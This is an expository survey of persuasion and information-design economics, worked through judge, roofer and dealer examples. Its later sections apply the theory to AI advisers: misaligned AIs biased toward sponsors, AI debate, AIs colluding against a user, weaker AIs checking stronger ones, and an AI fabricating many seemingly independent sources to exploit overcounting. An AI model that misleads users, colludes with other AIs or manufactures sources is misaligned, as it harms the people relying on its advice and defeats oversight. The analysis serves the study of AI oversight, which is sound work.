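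### Letting the sender decide, within limits

The roofer already knows the state of the roof, and the homeowner cannot make him prove it. What she can do is bind herself to follow his decision. With a bias of 0.12, he replaces the rotten share plus 12 points every time. Her expected loss is 0.12², or 0.0144, compared with about 0.035 from the best conversation. She pays for slightly too much work on every roof, but the work now follows the actual damage instead of one of two rough categories. (The model sets no upper limit on the action, so on a fully rotten roof he does 112 percent of the work, perhaps by replacing some sound guttering too.)

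A cap improves on this. If she lets him replace any share up to c, he reaches the cap on every roof that is more than c − b rotten. Those roofs are (c − b + 1)/2 rotten on average, and the cap is best when it equals that average, which gives c = 1 − b. She therefore lets him replace up to 88 percent. On roofs up to 76 percent rotten she still loses b², and on the rest the cap is right on average. Her total expected loss is

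b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

or about 0.0121 when b is 0.12.

| Bias b | Best conversation | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Bengt Holmström first posed the problem of how much freedom to give an informed agent, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano worked out the best limits in examples like this one. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that in this example full delegation beats conversation whenever conversation could convey any information. The loss from a conversation with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b², which is the entire loss from full delegation. With a cap on the agent's choices,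 delegation remains useful up to a bias of one half, twice the bias at which talk stops conveying information.

The homeowner faces the same temptation as the judge. When the roofer orders 62 percent, she can work out that the roof is 50 percent rotten and would like to cut the order back. If she is free to cut it, he will expect that and inflate the order, which returns them to cheap talk.

### Rules for accepting evidence

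If the sender already has evidence and cannot forge it, the receiver can announce in advance what evidence it will accept. Suppose a van has three parts that matter: the engine, the gearbox and the brakes. Each is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants the van only if at least two are good, which is true of half of all vans. The dealer knows the condition of every part but has time to show only one test report of his choice.

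If the buyer accepts any good report, seven vans in eight pass, including the three in eight that have only one good part, and the buyer is right 62.5 percent of the time. A buyer who accepts only a good engine report is right 75 percent of the time. This buyer still accepts vans whose only good part is the engine and rejects those whose only bad part is the engine, but no other rule does better. The narrower rule helps because the dealer can no longer pick whichever part is good.

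Glazer and Rubinstein studied rules of this kind in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), where the listener can check only one of two facts behind a request. In their later model the speaker chooses the evidence, as the dealer does here. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) explains that the best rule in that later model never has to be random, and that some equilibrium without commitment gives the receiver the same payoff. In the van example, if dealers with good engines always prove it, a good gearbox report suggests a bad engine. The van then has only an even chance of being worth buying, so the buyer does no worse by refusing it.

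But accepting any good report is an equilibrium too, because four of the seven vans that pass are worth buying. Commitment helps here by settling which equilibrium the two sides play. According to Hoefer and colleagues, the worst equilibrium can give the receiver as little as half the payoff from the best rule. They also show that no fast method for finding a rule can guarantee much more than half of the best payoff in every case, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A receiver can get half by always accepting or always refusing, whichever suits its prior.

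A rule offers less protection when the sender can lie. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012), the receiver publishes a set of conditions, and the sender must present a profile that meets them, but the profile need not be true. These conditions can screen senders only if those who should fail find it hard to invent a profile that passes, which would be easier for a much more capable sender.

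In some settings commitment adds nothing. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, give the example of a dean who wants to pay professors what they are worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth 30 but can hide it. Without commitment, the dean pays 90 to those who prove it and 50 to everyone else, the average value of those who show nothing. To make the professors worth 30 reveal their evidence, he would have to promise them at least as much as he pays those with no evidence. But they are worth less than that group, so paying them more than that group would move at least one group's salary further from its value.

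The theorem requires that every sender want the highest possible reward and be able to reveal all its evidence. If one sender can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, the first must also be able to imitate the third. The receiver must choose from a continuous range of actions and have a single best action for every belief, with its payoff falling steadily as it moves away from that action in either direction. The equilibrium must also be *truth-leaning*, meaning that senders reveal everything when they would gain nothing by hiding it, and the receiver takes unexpected evidence at face value. Hart and colleagues give examples showing that the result can fail when any of these conditions is missing. They also conclude that a rule forbidding courts to hold a defendant's silence against him, which is a commitment to ignore information, cannot improve verdicts in their model.

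Commitment becomes useful again if senders want different things. Suppose half of professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, while the other half are worth 30 and can prove it. The weaker professors want a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, nobody reveals evidence and everyone gets 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 70 for silence, the weaker professors are willing to reveal theirs, and his average error falls from 15 to 5. He needs the commitment because, once they have revealed their evidence, he knows the silent professors are worth 60 and would rather pay them that than 70.

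Yes-or-no decisions do not meet the theorem's conditions either. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) describes an aircraft maker whose new design is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the maker has damaging test results two times in three. The regulator approves only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the design is good. If the maker always disclosed bad results, the regulator would be 75 percent sure of a design presented without them and would approve it, so the maker would hide them. If the maker always hid them, the regulator would be only 50 percent sure and would reject every design, so a truth-leaning maker would have no reason to hide them. No truth-leaning equilibrium therefore exists. However, commitment does not help this regulator, because to get bad results disclosed it would have to approve designs it knew to be bad at least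 as often as designs without evidence.

Hart and colleagues also take the sender's evidence as given. Commitment raised the judge's payoff because her rule changed which investigation the prosecutor chose.

### When the receiver does not know the sender

Each of these devices requires the receiver to know something about the sender, and some mistakes are much more expensive than others.

| Device | What the receiver must know | What a mistake can cost |
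|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence can be, and what it costs the sender | At 0.9, if evidence can reach only 0.8: 70 correct verdicts instead of 92.5 |
| Random cost of 1 | How much the sender gains from the action in each state | Cost too rare (40 percent): payoff of 70. Too frequent (60 percent): 82 |
| Full delegation | That the bias is small | Above a bias of about 0.29, worse than ignoring the sender |
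| Delegation with a cap | The size of the bias | Cap of 0.88 with a true bias of 0.4: loss of 0.099, against 0.083 from ignoring the sender |
| Acceptance rule | Which evidence each kind of sender could show | Accepting any good report: right 62.5 percent of the time instead of 75 |

Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, ask what rule a receiver should commit to when it knows neither the sender's bias nor which investigations the sender can carry out. Their sender cares about the right decision but also prefers some actions to others, and this bias can have any size and direction. They judge a rule by its *regret*, the gap between what the receiver gets and the most it could have got had it known the sender's bias and available investigations. The rule with the smallest worst-case regret is always a *quota*, which fixes how often the receiver will take each action,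 so the receiver uses the evidence only to choose which cases get which action. For example, a chief executive may decide to dismiss 10 percent of a division whatever its manager reports, and use the manager's ratings only to choose whom.

Suppose the judge commits to convicting exactly 30 defendants in 100, the 30 with the strongest evidence against them. The prosecutor cannot change the number, so his taste for convictions no longer affects what he investigates. If he cares even slightly about correct verdicts, he runs the best investigation he can. If that investigation is perfect, the judge is always right. If he can't find out anything, she convicts 30 people at random and is right 58 times, 12 fewer than if she had acquitted everyone. A smaller quota limits this loss. The regret criterion gives a quota of 22 or 23, which never leaves her more than about nine correct verdicts short of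 the best she could have done. A judge who follows the evidence can fall 30 short, as she does against the original prosecutor.

Under a harsher rule, the receiver takes the sender's least favorite action unless he runs the best investigation available. Bergemann and colleagues show that this works as well as a quota if the receiver knows exactly what the sender wants and which investigations he can run. If the receiver is wrong about the available investigations, it punishes a sender who could not have complied. Suppose 70 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge threatens to acquit everyone unless the prosecutor runs a perfect investigation. If no such investigation exists, she acquits everyone and is right 30 times, compared with 70 if she had convicted everyone.

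Bergemann and colleagues think their model suits a generative AI agent whose training rewarded the style of its output rather than its accuracy. The model is less suited to a sender whose bias depends on the state, such as a lobbyist whose favorite policy changes with the economy. If the bias may depend on the state in any way, the best rule is still a quota, but one set for the least evidence the receiver is sure the sender has. A judge who cannot be sure the sender has any evidence should then commit to acquitting everyone, which gives her exactly the prior payoff.

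## Several senders with different aims

A receiver that can't commit to a rule may still be able to consult a second sender, as courts do when they hear a lawyer for each side. How much the second sender helps depends largely on whether it would lose by leaving the first sender's message unchallenged.

### A lawyer for the defense

The judge convicts when she is at least 50 percent sure of guilt. On his own, the prosecutor incriminates 60 of every 100 defendants, half of them innocent, and she convicts all 60. Suppose a defense lawyer, who gets a payoff of 1 for every acquittal, can order any investigation the prosecutor could, including further tests on the people the prosecutor incriminates. The lawyer orders a test that identifies the 30 innocent people among them, and convictions fall from 60 to 30.

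No other partly revealing outcome lasts either, because whenever the judge is in doubt about a group of defendants, one of the lawyers is losing every case in it and can only gain from more evidence. If she is 40 percent sure that each defendant in the group is guilty, she acquits them all, and the prosecutor gains by ordering a test that finds the guilty ones. If she is 70 percent sure, she convicts them all, and the defense gains by ordering a test that finds the innocent ones. The investigations stop when she is certain, and she gets all 100 verdicts right instead of 70.

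The defense lawyer's test works because it targets the people the prosecutor incriminated. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) allow such targeting by letting each sender's investigation depend in any way on the others' results. They show that more competition then tends to increase the information revealed.

Competition need not reveal every detail of the state. If some defendants are guilty of theft and others of robbery, but the judge can only convict or acquit, neither lawyer gains by showing which crime it was. The judge loses nothing, because she still learns the right verdict. As Collina and colleagues point out, Ravindran and Cui's theorem on senders with exactly opposed aims guarantees full revelation only if the receiver has a different best action in every state.

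Two prosecutors would inform the judge less reliably than a prosecutor and a defense lawyer would. In one equilibrium, both prosecutors reveal everything, since neither can hide what the other reveals. In another, which both prefer, one runs the original investigation and the other does nothing, because no evidence can produce more than 60 convictions. This second equilibrium doesn't exist when a defense lawyer replaces one of the prosecutors.

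### Rivals who hold the same evidence

Opposed senders can also protect a receiver who isn't skeptical. In the earlier example, a product reviewer who might have been working for either of two rival manufacturers left half of all test results unpublished. Suppose instead that each manufacturer has its own reviewer and both reviewers have the result. One publishes values above 1/2 and the other publishes values below 1/2, so together they publish every result. The buyer doesn't have to infer anything from silence, or even know which reviewer works for whom.

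If both reviewers worked for the van's manufacturer, a buyer who drew no inference from silence would see only the results above 1/2, and adding ten more reviewers on the same side wouldn't change this. A skeptical buyer could learn everything from one of them. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, reach similar conclusions more generally. Competition may be unnecessary if the receiver is sophisticated and knows what the senders want and which facts matter. If the receiver is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but making the senders' interests sufficiently opposed can reduce or remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

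The reviewers also need to have the evidence. Suppose each has the test result half the time, independently of the other, and a reviewer without it can't prove that they lack it. A high value is then published only if the manufacturer's reviewer has it, and a low one only if the rival's reviewer does. Half of all results go unpublished, although at least one reviewer has the result three-quarters of the time. Extra reviewers on the same side are now useful, because one may have the result when another doesn't. With three on each side, seven results in eight are published.

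Competition is weaker when each sender knows only about its own product, because no sender can reveal what a rival leaves out. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, model sellers who compete for one buyer by committing to disclose information about their own offers. Each seller discloses more as the number of sellers grows, but reaches full disclosure only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

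### Experts who can only talk

Even if senders have no evidence, the receiver can compare their reports. Suppose two roofers, each with a bias of 0.12, inspect the same roof and report at the same time, and the homeowner acts on the lower report. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise the homeowner's action by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it, so both tell the truth. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that two fully informed senders biased in the same direction can always reveal everything in this way.

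The arrangement fails if the second roofer hears the first one's report. The first adds 12 points, and the second agrees because the exaggeration benefits him too. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, study experts who speak in turn and find that they never reveal everything they know. Consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. When the biases are opposite, a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may lead to full revelation.

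Opposed experts who report at the same time can also reveal everything if their biases are small, but only if the receiver responds strangely to disagreement. Suppose the second expert is an insurance assessor who wants 12 points less of the roof replaced than the homeowner does. The roofer reports 50 percent rot and the assessor 40. If the homeowner splits the difference, whichever expert lied gains. To deter both, she has to replace at least 64 percent of the roof or at most 26 percent, though neither expert reported a figure close to these. An honest measuring error of a few points could therefore cause a large mistake. Ambrus and Takahashi also worry about beliefs that jump far from both reports. When they rule out such jumps, full revelation becomes much rarer.

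### Asking about the work that someone else would do

A receiver with several things to decide can get honest advice without these punishments. Suppose the homeowner must also decide how large a boiler to buy, and a roofer and a heating engineer have each inspected both the roof and the heating. The roofer wants her to buy too much roofing but has no reason to mislead her about the boiler, and the reverse is true of the engineer. She can therefore ask the roofer about the boiler and the engineer about the roof. Both will answer honestly, however large their biases, because neither is biased about the decision their answer affects.

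*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that this works in almost all cases with two or more senders and several dimensions. The senders' biases only have to point in different directions, even if they don't match separate subjects as neatly as they do here. The receiver asks each sender about the combination of issues on which her interests and that sender's agree. She has to know the directions of the biases, and each sender has to know about the part of the decision that the other would distort.

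Ambrus and Takahashi show that limits on the possible decisions can make the scheme fail. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Without such limits, she could take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. But if spending can't be negative, one analyst can report a figure that, added to the other's honest one, exceeds the whole budget. She must then choose a different split, and the liar may prefer it to the one she would have chosen after an honest report.

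Full revelation remains possible if the two biases are small compared with the range of possible states. If the biases can be arbitrarily large, full revelation requires them to point in similar directions. Even when they don't, the senders can convey some information as long as the biases are not exactly opposed, however large they are, whereas a single roofer with a bias of 1/4 or more conveys nothing.

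The policymaker may also be unsure what her advisers want. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) studies two senders whose biases have uncertain directions and sizes. Whenever full revelation is possible, it is possible with only small punishments for small deviations. In the laboratory experiment in *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016), full revelation was possible in theory, but senders exaggerated and usually conveyed only part of what they knew.

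### Competing AI advisers

Collina and colleagues apply the idea of competition to a user who consults several AIs, none of which shares the user's aims. They assume that the user's payoff is close to a weighted average of the AIs' payoffs. If u(a, y) is the user's payoff from action a in state y, and U₁ to U_k are the payoffs of k AIs, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant c such that

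|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In geometric terms, the user's payoff function, give or take a constant, lies within ε of the *convex hull* of the AIs' functions, the set of all their weighted averages. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. The user doesn't have to know the weights, which only have to exist.

The main example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI's payoff is the patient's health plus a bonus if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. With three companies and equal bonuses, any prescription earns exactly one AI the bonus. The biases therefore cancel in the average payoff, which is the patient's health plus a third of the bonus whichever drug the doctor chooses. The constant c removes that third, so ε is zero.

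Each AI commits to rules for conversation and cares about what the user does, whether or not the user relies on that AI.

1. In equilibrium, no AI would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use.
2. Under the paper's conditions, the user ends up taking the same actions whichever AI makes this switch. The switch can therefore be treated as a single alternative outcome, which no AI prefers to the equilibrium.
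3. It follows that the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs is no higher in the alternative than in equilibrium.
4. This average tracks the user's payoff to within ε in both outcomes, so the user's payoff in equilibrium is at most 2ε below what an aligned AI would bring.

The paper's three main theorems rely on different behavior by the user.

| | What the user does | What else must be true | Guaranteed payoff in every equilibrium |
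|---|---|---|---|
| **First theorem** | Knows all the rules, talks to every AI, updates correctly and acts optimally | One aligned AI could teach the user exactly which action is best | Within 2ε of what an aligned AI would bring |
| **Second theorem** | Honestly reports an estimate for each action in every round, then chooses better actions more often | The user's own information matters less once the AI's is known | Within 2ε of the best possible payoff, minus losses from unfinished conversation and imperfect choice |
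| **Third theorem** | Works out how well each AI would serve them, then uses only the best one | Nothing further | Within 2ε of what an aligned AI would bring |

The second theorem allows for imperfect choice, but its guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. Under its formula, a user with only two possible actions would need on the order of 10²⁴ rounds to guarantee a payoff within 0.2 of the best possible, even if ε is zero. This is the worst case, and real conversations may converge much sooner. The third theorem seems closer to practice, because companies already test several AI products before signing a contract with one. But it requires a fair test of every product, and its benchmark is what one aligned AI could achieve within the same limits on conversation.

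Advisers with opposed aims may not help a decision maker if they don't respond to each other. In another example from the paper, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer each design an investigation as if the other didn't exist. The judge would convict everyone on her prior, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defense lawyer's investigation clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Out of 90 defendants, the judge acquits 30 innocent and 30 guilty people and convicts the other 30, so she is right 60 times, the same as if she had ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone. Since the lawyers' payoff functions add up to hers, she fails to benefit because they don't compete.

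*AI debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is the zero-sum case. Two AIs argue about a question, a human picks the winner, and each AI's only goal is to win. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Collina and colleagues extend the idea to any number of AIs that may share some goals and try to influence what the user does.

### How closely existing models meet the condition

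Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of AIs match a user better than single AIs do. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini played an ordinary person and rated the morality of 1,000 scenarios. The researchers produced 100 rephrased versions of the prompt, each representing a failed attempt to copy that person's values. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version. In another test, the target was real viewers' average movie ratings, and the reduction was 71 percent when the weights had to add up to one and 75 percent when they did not.

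A plain average did much worse, and for the movies it was worse than the best single version. The best combinations with unrestricted totals used about 18 of the 100 versions for the moral scenarios and 26 for the movies. The researchers also compared the answers that nine language models gave to opinion polls with those of 50 randomly chosen respondents per survey panel. The best combination again came consistently closer to the respondents' answers than the best single model did.

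These results support the general idea, but they don't measure ε as the theorems define it. A 52 percent fall in squared error lowers the typical error by only about 31 percent. The theorems also require a close fit for every action and state that could matter, and a fit that is good on average can still have a large error on the one question where the AIs want to mislead the user.

A separate test simulated competition among five or six AIs with different payoffs. The user picked the AI whose rule served them best, and the AIs then took turns changing their rules. An AI that the user hadn't picked could gain only by offering a rule that both it and the user preferred to the current one. The user's payoff was never below the theoretical minimum and was usually above it. Adding a second AI significantly raised the user's payoff in most cases.

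The approach is most attractive if AI developers all aim at the user's interests but miss in different directions. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of AIs will satisfy the condition with equal weights. For ten actions and ten states, the paper's formula shows that about 1,660 AIs are enough to be 95 percent sure that ε is at most 0.05. Far fewer might be enough, but the errors must be independent. If developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, the models are likely to share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

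### Shared aims and collusion

Suppose every medical AI gains an extra 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. Every weighted average then includes the same 0.2, and the best choice of c still leaves an error of 0.1 whether or not she prescribes, so ε is 0.1 however many AIs there are. If a drug would leave a patient worse off by less than 0.2, every AI still benefits when the doctor prescribes it, so none has a reason to warn her. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only ensures a result within 2ε, or 0.2, of what she would get with an aligned AI. Adding one AI that has no stake in prescribing would help more than adding ten that share the bias.

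Senders may also coordinate. The homeowner who trusts the lower of two reports is safe only while one roofer expects the other to be honest. If both add 12 points, she does exactly what they want, and neither has any reason to stop. Her expected loss is then about 0.013, less than the 0.035 from the best conversation with one roofer. With a bias of 0.4, her expected loss is about 0.117, more than the 0.083 from ignoring both. If she suspects the agreement, she will discount their reports and learn no more from two roofers than from one.

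The prosecutor and the defense lawyer cannot both gain by colluding, because a conviction helps one and hurts the other. Senders who share some aims may both gain by colluding, even in equilibrium, because an equilibrium only rules out gains from one sender acting alone. According to Yachbes and Tardos, Gentzkow and Kamenica identify conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones. A user therefore has reason to prefer AIs from developers with opposed interests and to keep the AIs from communicating with each other.

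### A weaker opponent

In the theorems of Collina and colleagues, all the AIs have the same information, so any of them could expose what the others leave out. A rival who knows less may offer no protection. This could happen if the defense lawyer can prove only some innocent clients innocent, and the judge and the prosecutor both know what share.

| Share of innocent clients whom the defense can clear | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
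|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 80% | 44 | 14 | 86 |
| 90% | 37 | 7 | 93 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A defense lawyer who can clear half of the innocent clients doesn't help the judge, because the prosecutor responds by incriminating twice as many innocent people. He now incriminates 60, the defense clears 30 of them, and the judge convicts the other 30 along with the guilty. The judge benefits only if the defense can clear more than four in seven innocent clients, because by then the prosecutor is incriminating everyone and can't compensate any further. A less capable AI that checks a more capable one could similarly catch many misleading claims without improving the user's decisions.

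### Whether the AIs would reach an equilibrium

All these guarantees assume that the senders have reached an equilibrium. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard and that computing even one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard. No known method solves either problem quickly in every case.

The proof by Collina and colleagues requires only that no AI would gain by switching to one particular rule, that of an aligned adviser. The hardness of finding a best rule therefore does less damage to the proof than it would if each AI had to find one. If the AIs overlook gains of up to 0.05 from switching to the aligned adviser's rule, the user's guarantee falls by at most 0.05.

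A greater worry is that AIs may improve their rules only in small steps. Hossain and colleagues use a neural network to search for *local* equilibria, in which no sender gains by changing its rule slightly. Some of the equilibria they find are better for the players than full revelation. The gain must go to the senders, because a receiver can't do better than under full revelation. Switching to an aligned adviser's rule may be a large change, and senders who test only small changes might never discover that it would benefit them.

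Even in a true equilibrium, the user has to combine what several AIs reveal and draw the right conclusion. *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which receivers earned more with two senders than with one, although the senders did not reveal everything. Collina and colleagues model a single user, or many who all want the same thing, but AIs whose biases cancel for one user may share a bias against another.

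## Receivers who misread the sender, update imperfectly or decide as a group

The guarantee of at least the prior payoff assumes a receiver who knows the sender's strategy, updates by Bayes' rule, chooses the best action and decides alone. People often don't meet these conditions, and how much they lose as a result depends a good deal on whether they believe the sender too much or too little.

### Taking messages at face value

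The judge who trusted the reports a prosecutor had rewritten reasoned soundly, but from a mistaken belief about his strategy. Her verdicts could be right in as few as 30 cases out of 100, while ignoring him would make her right in 70.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender whose audience includes both credulous and sophisticated people. In one of their applications, a financial analyst knows what a share is really worth, x, and wants investors on average to value it at x + b. A fraction q of investors believe whatever figure he announces. The rest know his strategy and work back from his figure to the truth. If he announces m, the average valuation is (1 − q)x + qm. Setting this equal to x + b gives

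m = x + b/q

If the sender wants investors' average valuation to be $2 too high and a fifth of investors are credulous, he announces a figure $10 too high. Sophisticated investors subtract $10 and learn the exact value, while credulous ones overvalue the share by $10. If the share's value typically differs from its average by $8, credulous investors would do better to ignore him and value the share at that average.

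When fewer investors are credulous, each credulous investor is worse off. If education cut their share from 20 to 5 percent, the analyst would exaggerate by $40. With squared losses, the total damage would be four times as large, although the investors who had learned to correct for his exaggeration would lose nothing. Routine discounting doesn't help credulous investors either, because if they subtract $5 from every forecast without working out his strategy, he adds another $5.

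Sophisticated investors benefit from the presence of credulous ones. A biased sender can convey only rough categories in pure cheap talk, but when some investors are credulous he can convey the exact value, because exaggerating further would push the average valuation higher than he wants. Kartik and colleagues see a case for rules that separate a bank's analysts from its deal-makers, since such rules would protect credulous investors without hurting sophisticated ones.

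The result holds only if the state has no upper limit. A roofer can't claim that more than 100 percent of a roof is rotten, so roofers describing the worst roofs would all make the same claim. Less informative equilibria may also exist. If the analyst faces a single investor who might be credulous, the analyst no longer gets exactly what he wants, because the investor's valuation is always either too low or too high for him. The analyst still exaggerates, even if he wrongly believes the investor could be credulous.

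### Persuading without new facts

A sender can also persuade by reinterpreting facts that the receiver already has. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2019), the sender offers a "model", an account of how likely the known data would be in each state. The receiver starts with a default model and switches to the sender's if it makes the data at least as likely as the default does.

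In their example, a broker wants an investor to buy an actively managed fund. The investor thinks 20 percent of such funds are good, and will buy if at least 50 percent sure that this one is good. The fund had high returns last year. By the investor's default account, 75 percent of good funds and 25 percent of bad ones have high returns. The probability of high returns is then 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35 percent, and the investor is 0.15/0.35, or 43 percent, sure that the fund is good.

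The broker would like to say that all good funds and no bad ones have high returns. The investor rejects this account because it makes high returns only 20 percent likely, compared with 35 percent under the default. The broker does best to say that all good funds and 18.75 percent of bad ones have high returns. This account also makes high returns 35 percent likely, so the investor accepts it, becomes 57 percent sure that the fund is good, and buys.

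The same reasoning gives a general limit. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the data in any one state is at most one, and the sender's account must make the data at least as likely overall as the default does. Therefore

posterior ≤ prior ÷ probability of the data under the default account

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a sender can produce any belief within this limit if the receiver will consider any account. The limit offers little protection when the data are detailed, because any particular outcome is then unlikely. Suppose last year's return could fall in any of ten ranges, each with a 10 percent chance for good and bad funds alike. The return is then no guide to quality, and an investor who ignores it buys no funds and is right 80 times in 100. But whichever range comes up, the broker can say that good funds always land in it and bad ones never do. This account makes the observed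 range 20 percent likely, compared with 10 percent under the default, so the investor accepts it and becomes certain that the fund is good. The investor therefore buys every fund and is right 20 times in 100.

Beliefs here rise whatever the data are, which Bayes plausibility rules out for a receiver who reasons correctly. The investor overlooks that the broker chose the explanation after seeing the return and would have had an explanation ready for any other return. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this mistake to the difficulty researchers have in adjusting for the number of hypotheses someone tried on the same data.

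The investor could insist on hearing how to read each possible result before it arrives. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) studies a decision maker who accepts an interpretation of upcoming news only if it gets the overall frequency of each kind of news right. Suppose 40 percent of good funds and 40 percent of bad funds have high returns. The broker can claim that all good funds and a quarter of bad ones do, since this also adds up to 40 percent of all funds. The investor then buys only after high returns, 40 times in 100, and makes the right decision 56 times, which is better than 20 but well below the 80 from ignoring the broker. A Bayesian with this prior and threshold could also be persuaded to buy at most 40 percent of the time, so the investor's test limits how often the broker succeeds but does not restore the guarantee.

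Competition between senders with opposite aims returns the receiver to the prior. One of them can always say that the data were bound to turn out this way whatever the state. No account fits the data better, and a receiver who accepts it keeps the prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the prior is then the only equilibrium belief if the receiver is open to any account. A jury that hears both sides reinterpret the same evidence therefore reaches the verdict it would have reached without that evidence. The judge gained much more when the two lawyers could order further tests. Evidence whose meaning nobody disputes still counts, and enough of it defeats any reinterpretation, but more disputed evidence helps the sender.

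A rival who insists on the literal truth is at a disadvantage. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. If the same unknown chance of success applied to all five, and every value was equally likely beforehand, the next company has a 57 percent chance. A persuader can convince an investor who is open to any account that the chance is as high as 99 percent, even if a rival explains the true account, because this exact sequence is only 1.7 percent likely under the true account. A rival willing to use a false account that leads to the correct 57 percent can choose one that fits the sequence 29 times better, which limits the persuader to 76 percent.

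In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen let the sender influence how the receiver understands the messages. According to de Clippel and Zhang, such a sender can sometimes persuade the receiver completely.

### Updating too much or too little

Even a receiver who knows the sender's strategy may miscalculate. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study errors that always turn a given correct posterior into the same wrong belief. The sender can then find its best rule by concavification, as before, after working out how the receiver will act at each correct posterior. Many common errors fit a formula that the economist David Grether proposed:

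believed odds = (strength of the evidence)^β × (prior odds)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, α and β both equal one. People who neglect base rates have an α below one, and people who read too little into evidence have a β below one. Another common error is to move only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. In the table, the judge makes these errors and the prosecutor knows about them.

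| How the judge updates | True probability of guilt at which she convicts | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| Moves four-fifths of the way | 0.55 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Underweights evidence (β = ½) | 0.70 | 42.9 | 87.1 |
| Underweights the prior (α = ½) | 0.40 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| Ignores the prior (α = 0) | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |

Underreaction helps this judge, as a strict standard of proof did, because the prosecutor has to supply better evidence. If the judge moved only two-sevenths of the way from her prior to the correct belief, only perfect evidence would persuade her, and she would get every verdict right. If she moved any less, she would never convict and would again be right only 70 percent of the time. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar benefit for a buyer who is biased against a product and would buy too often if she updated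 correctly.

The guarantee still holds when the receiver underreacts, whatever the sender does. Suppose her belief lies on the straight line between the prior and the correct posterior. Let a be the action she chooses and a₀ the best action under the prior.

1. At the prior, a is no better than a₀.
2. At her actual belief, a is at least as good as a₀, because she chose it.
3. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so the advantage of a over a₀ changes at a steady rate along the line. It has not fallen between the prior and her belief, so it doesn't fall between her belief and the correct posterior either.
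4. At the correct posterior, a is therefore still at least as good as a₀, and switching to it costs her nothing on average.

*The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) reports that a malevolent party screening an agent who updates imperfectly can impose an arbitrarily large expected loss on one who overreacts, but can't exploit one who underreacts. A receiver who is unsure how much to read into a capable sender's message is therefore safer giving it too little weight than too much. For example, if the prosecutor calls everyone guilty, the correct posterior equals the prior, so a judge who changes her belief at all has overreacted.

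People can easily overreact to evidence by counting it several times. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and an investigation incriminates all of them and nine in ten of the innocent. Of the 93 people it incriminates, 30 are guilty, so the judge should be 32 percent sure of guilt and acquit. The prosecutor then calls nine experts who all rely on this one investigation, and the judge treats their reports as independent. She multiplies the odds of guilt by 10/9 nine times and becomes 53 percent sure. She convicts all 93 and is right in 37 of the 100 cases. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that, with enough such reports, a sender can get close to its best possible payoff. An AI that can produce many seemingly separate sources with little effort might exploit this error more easily than a prosecutor could.

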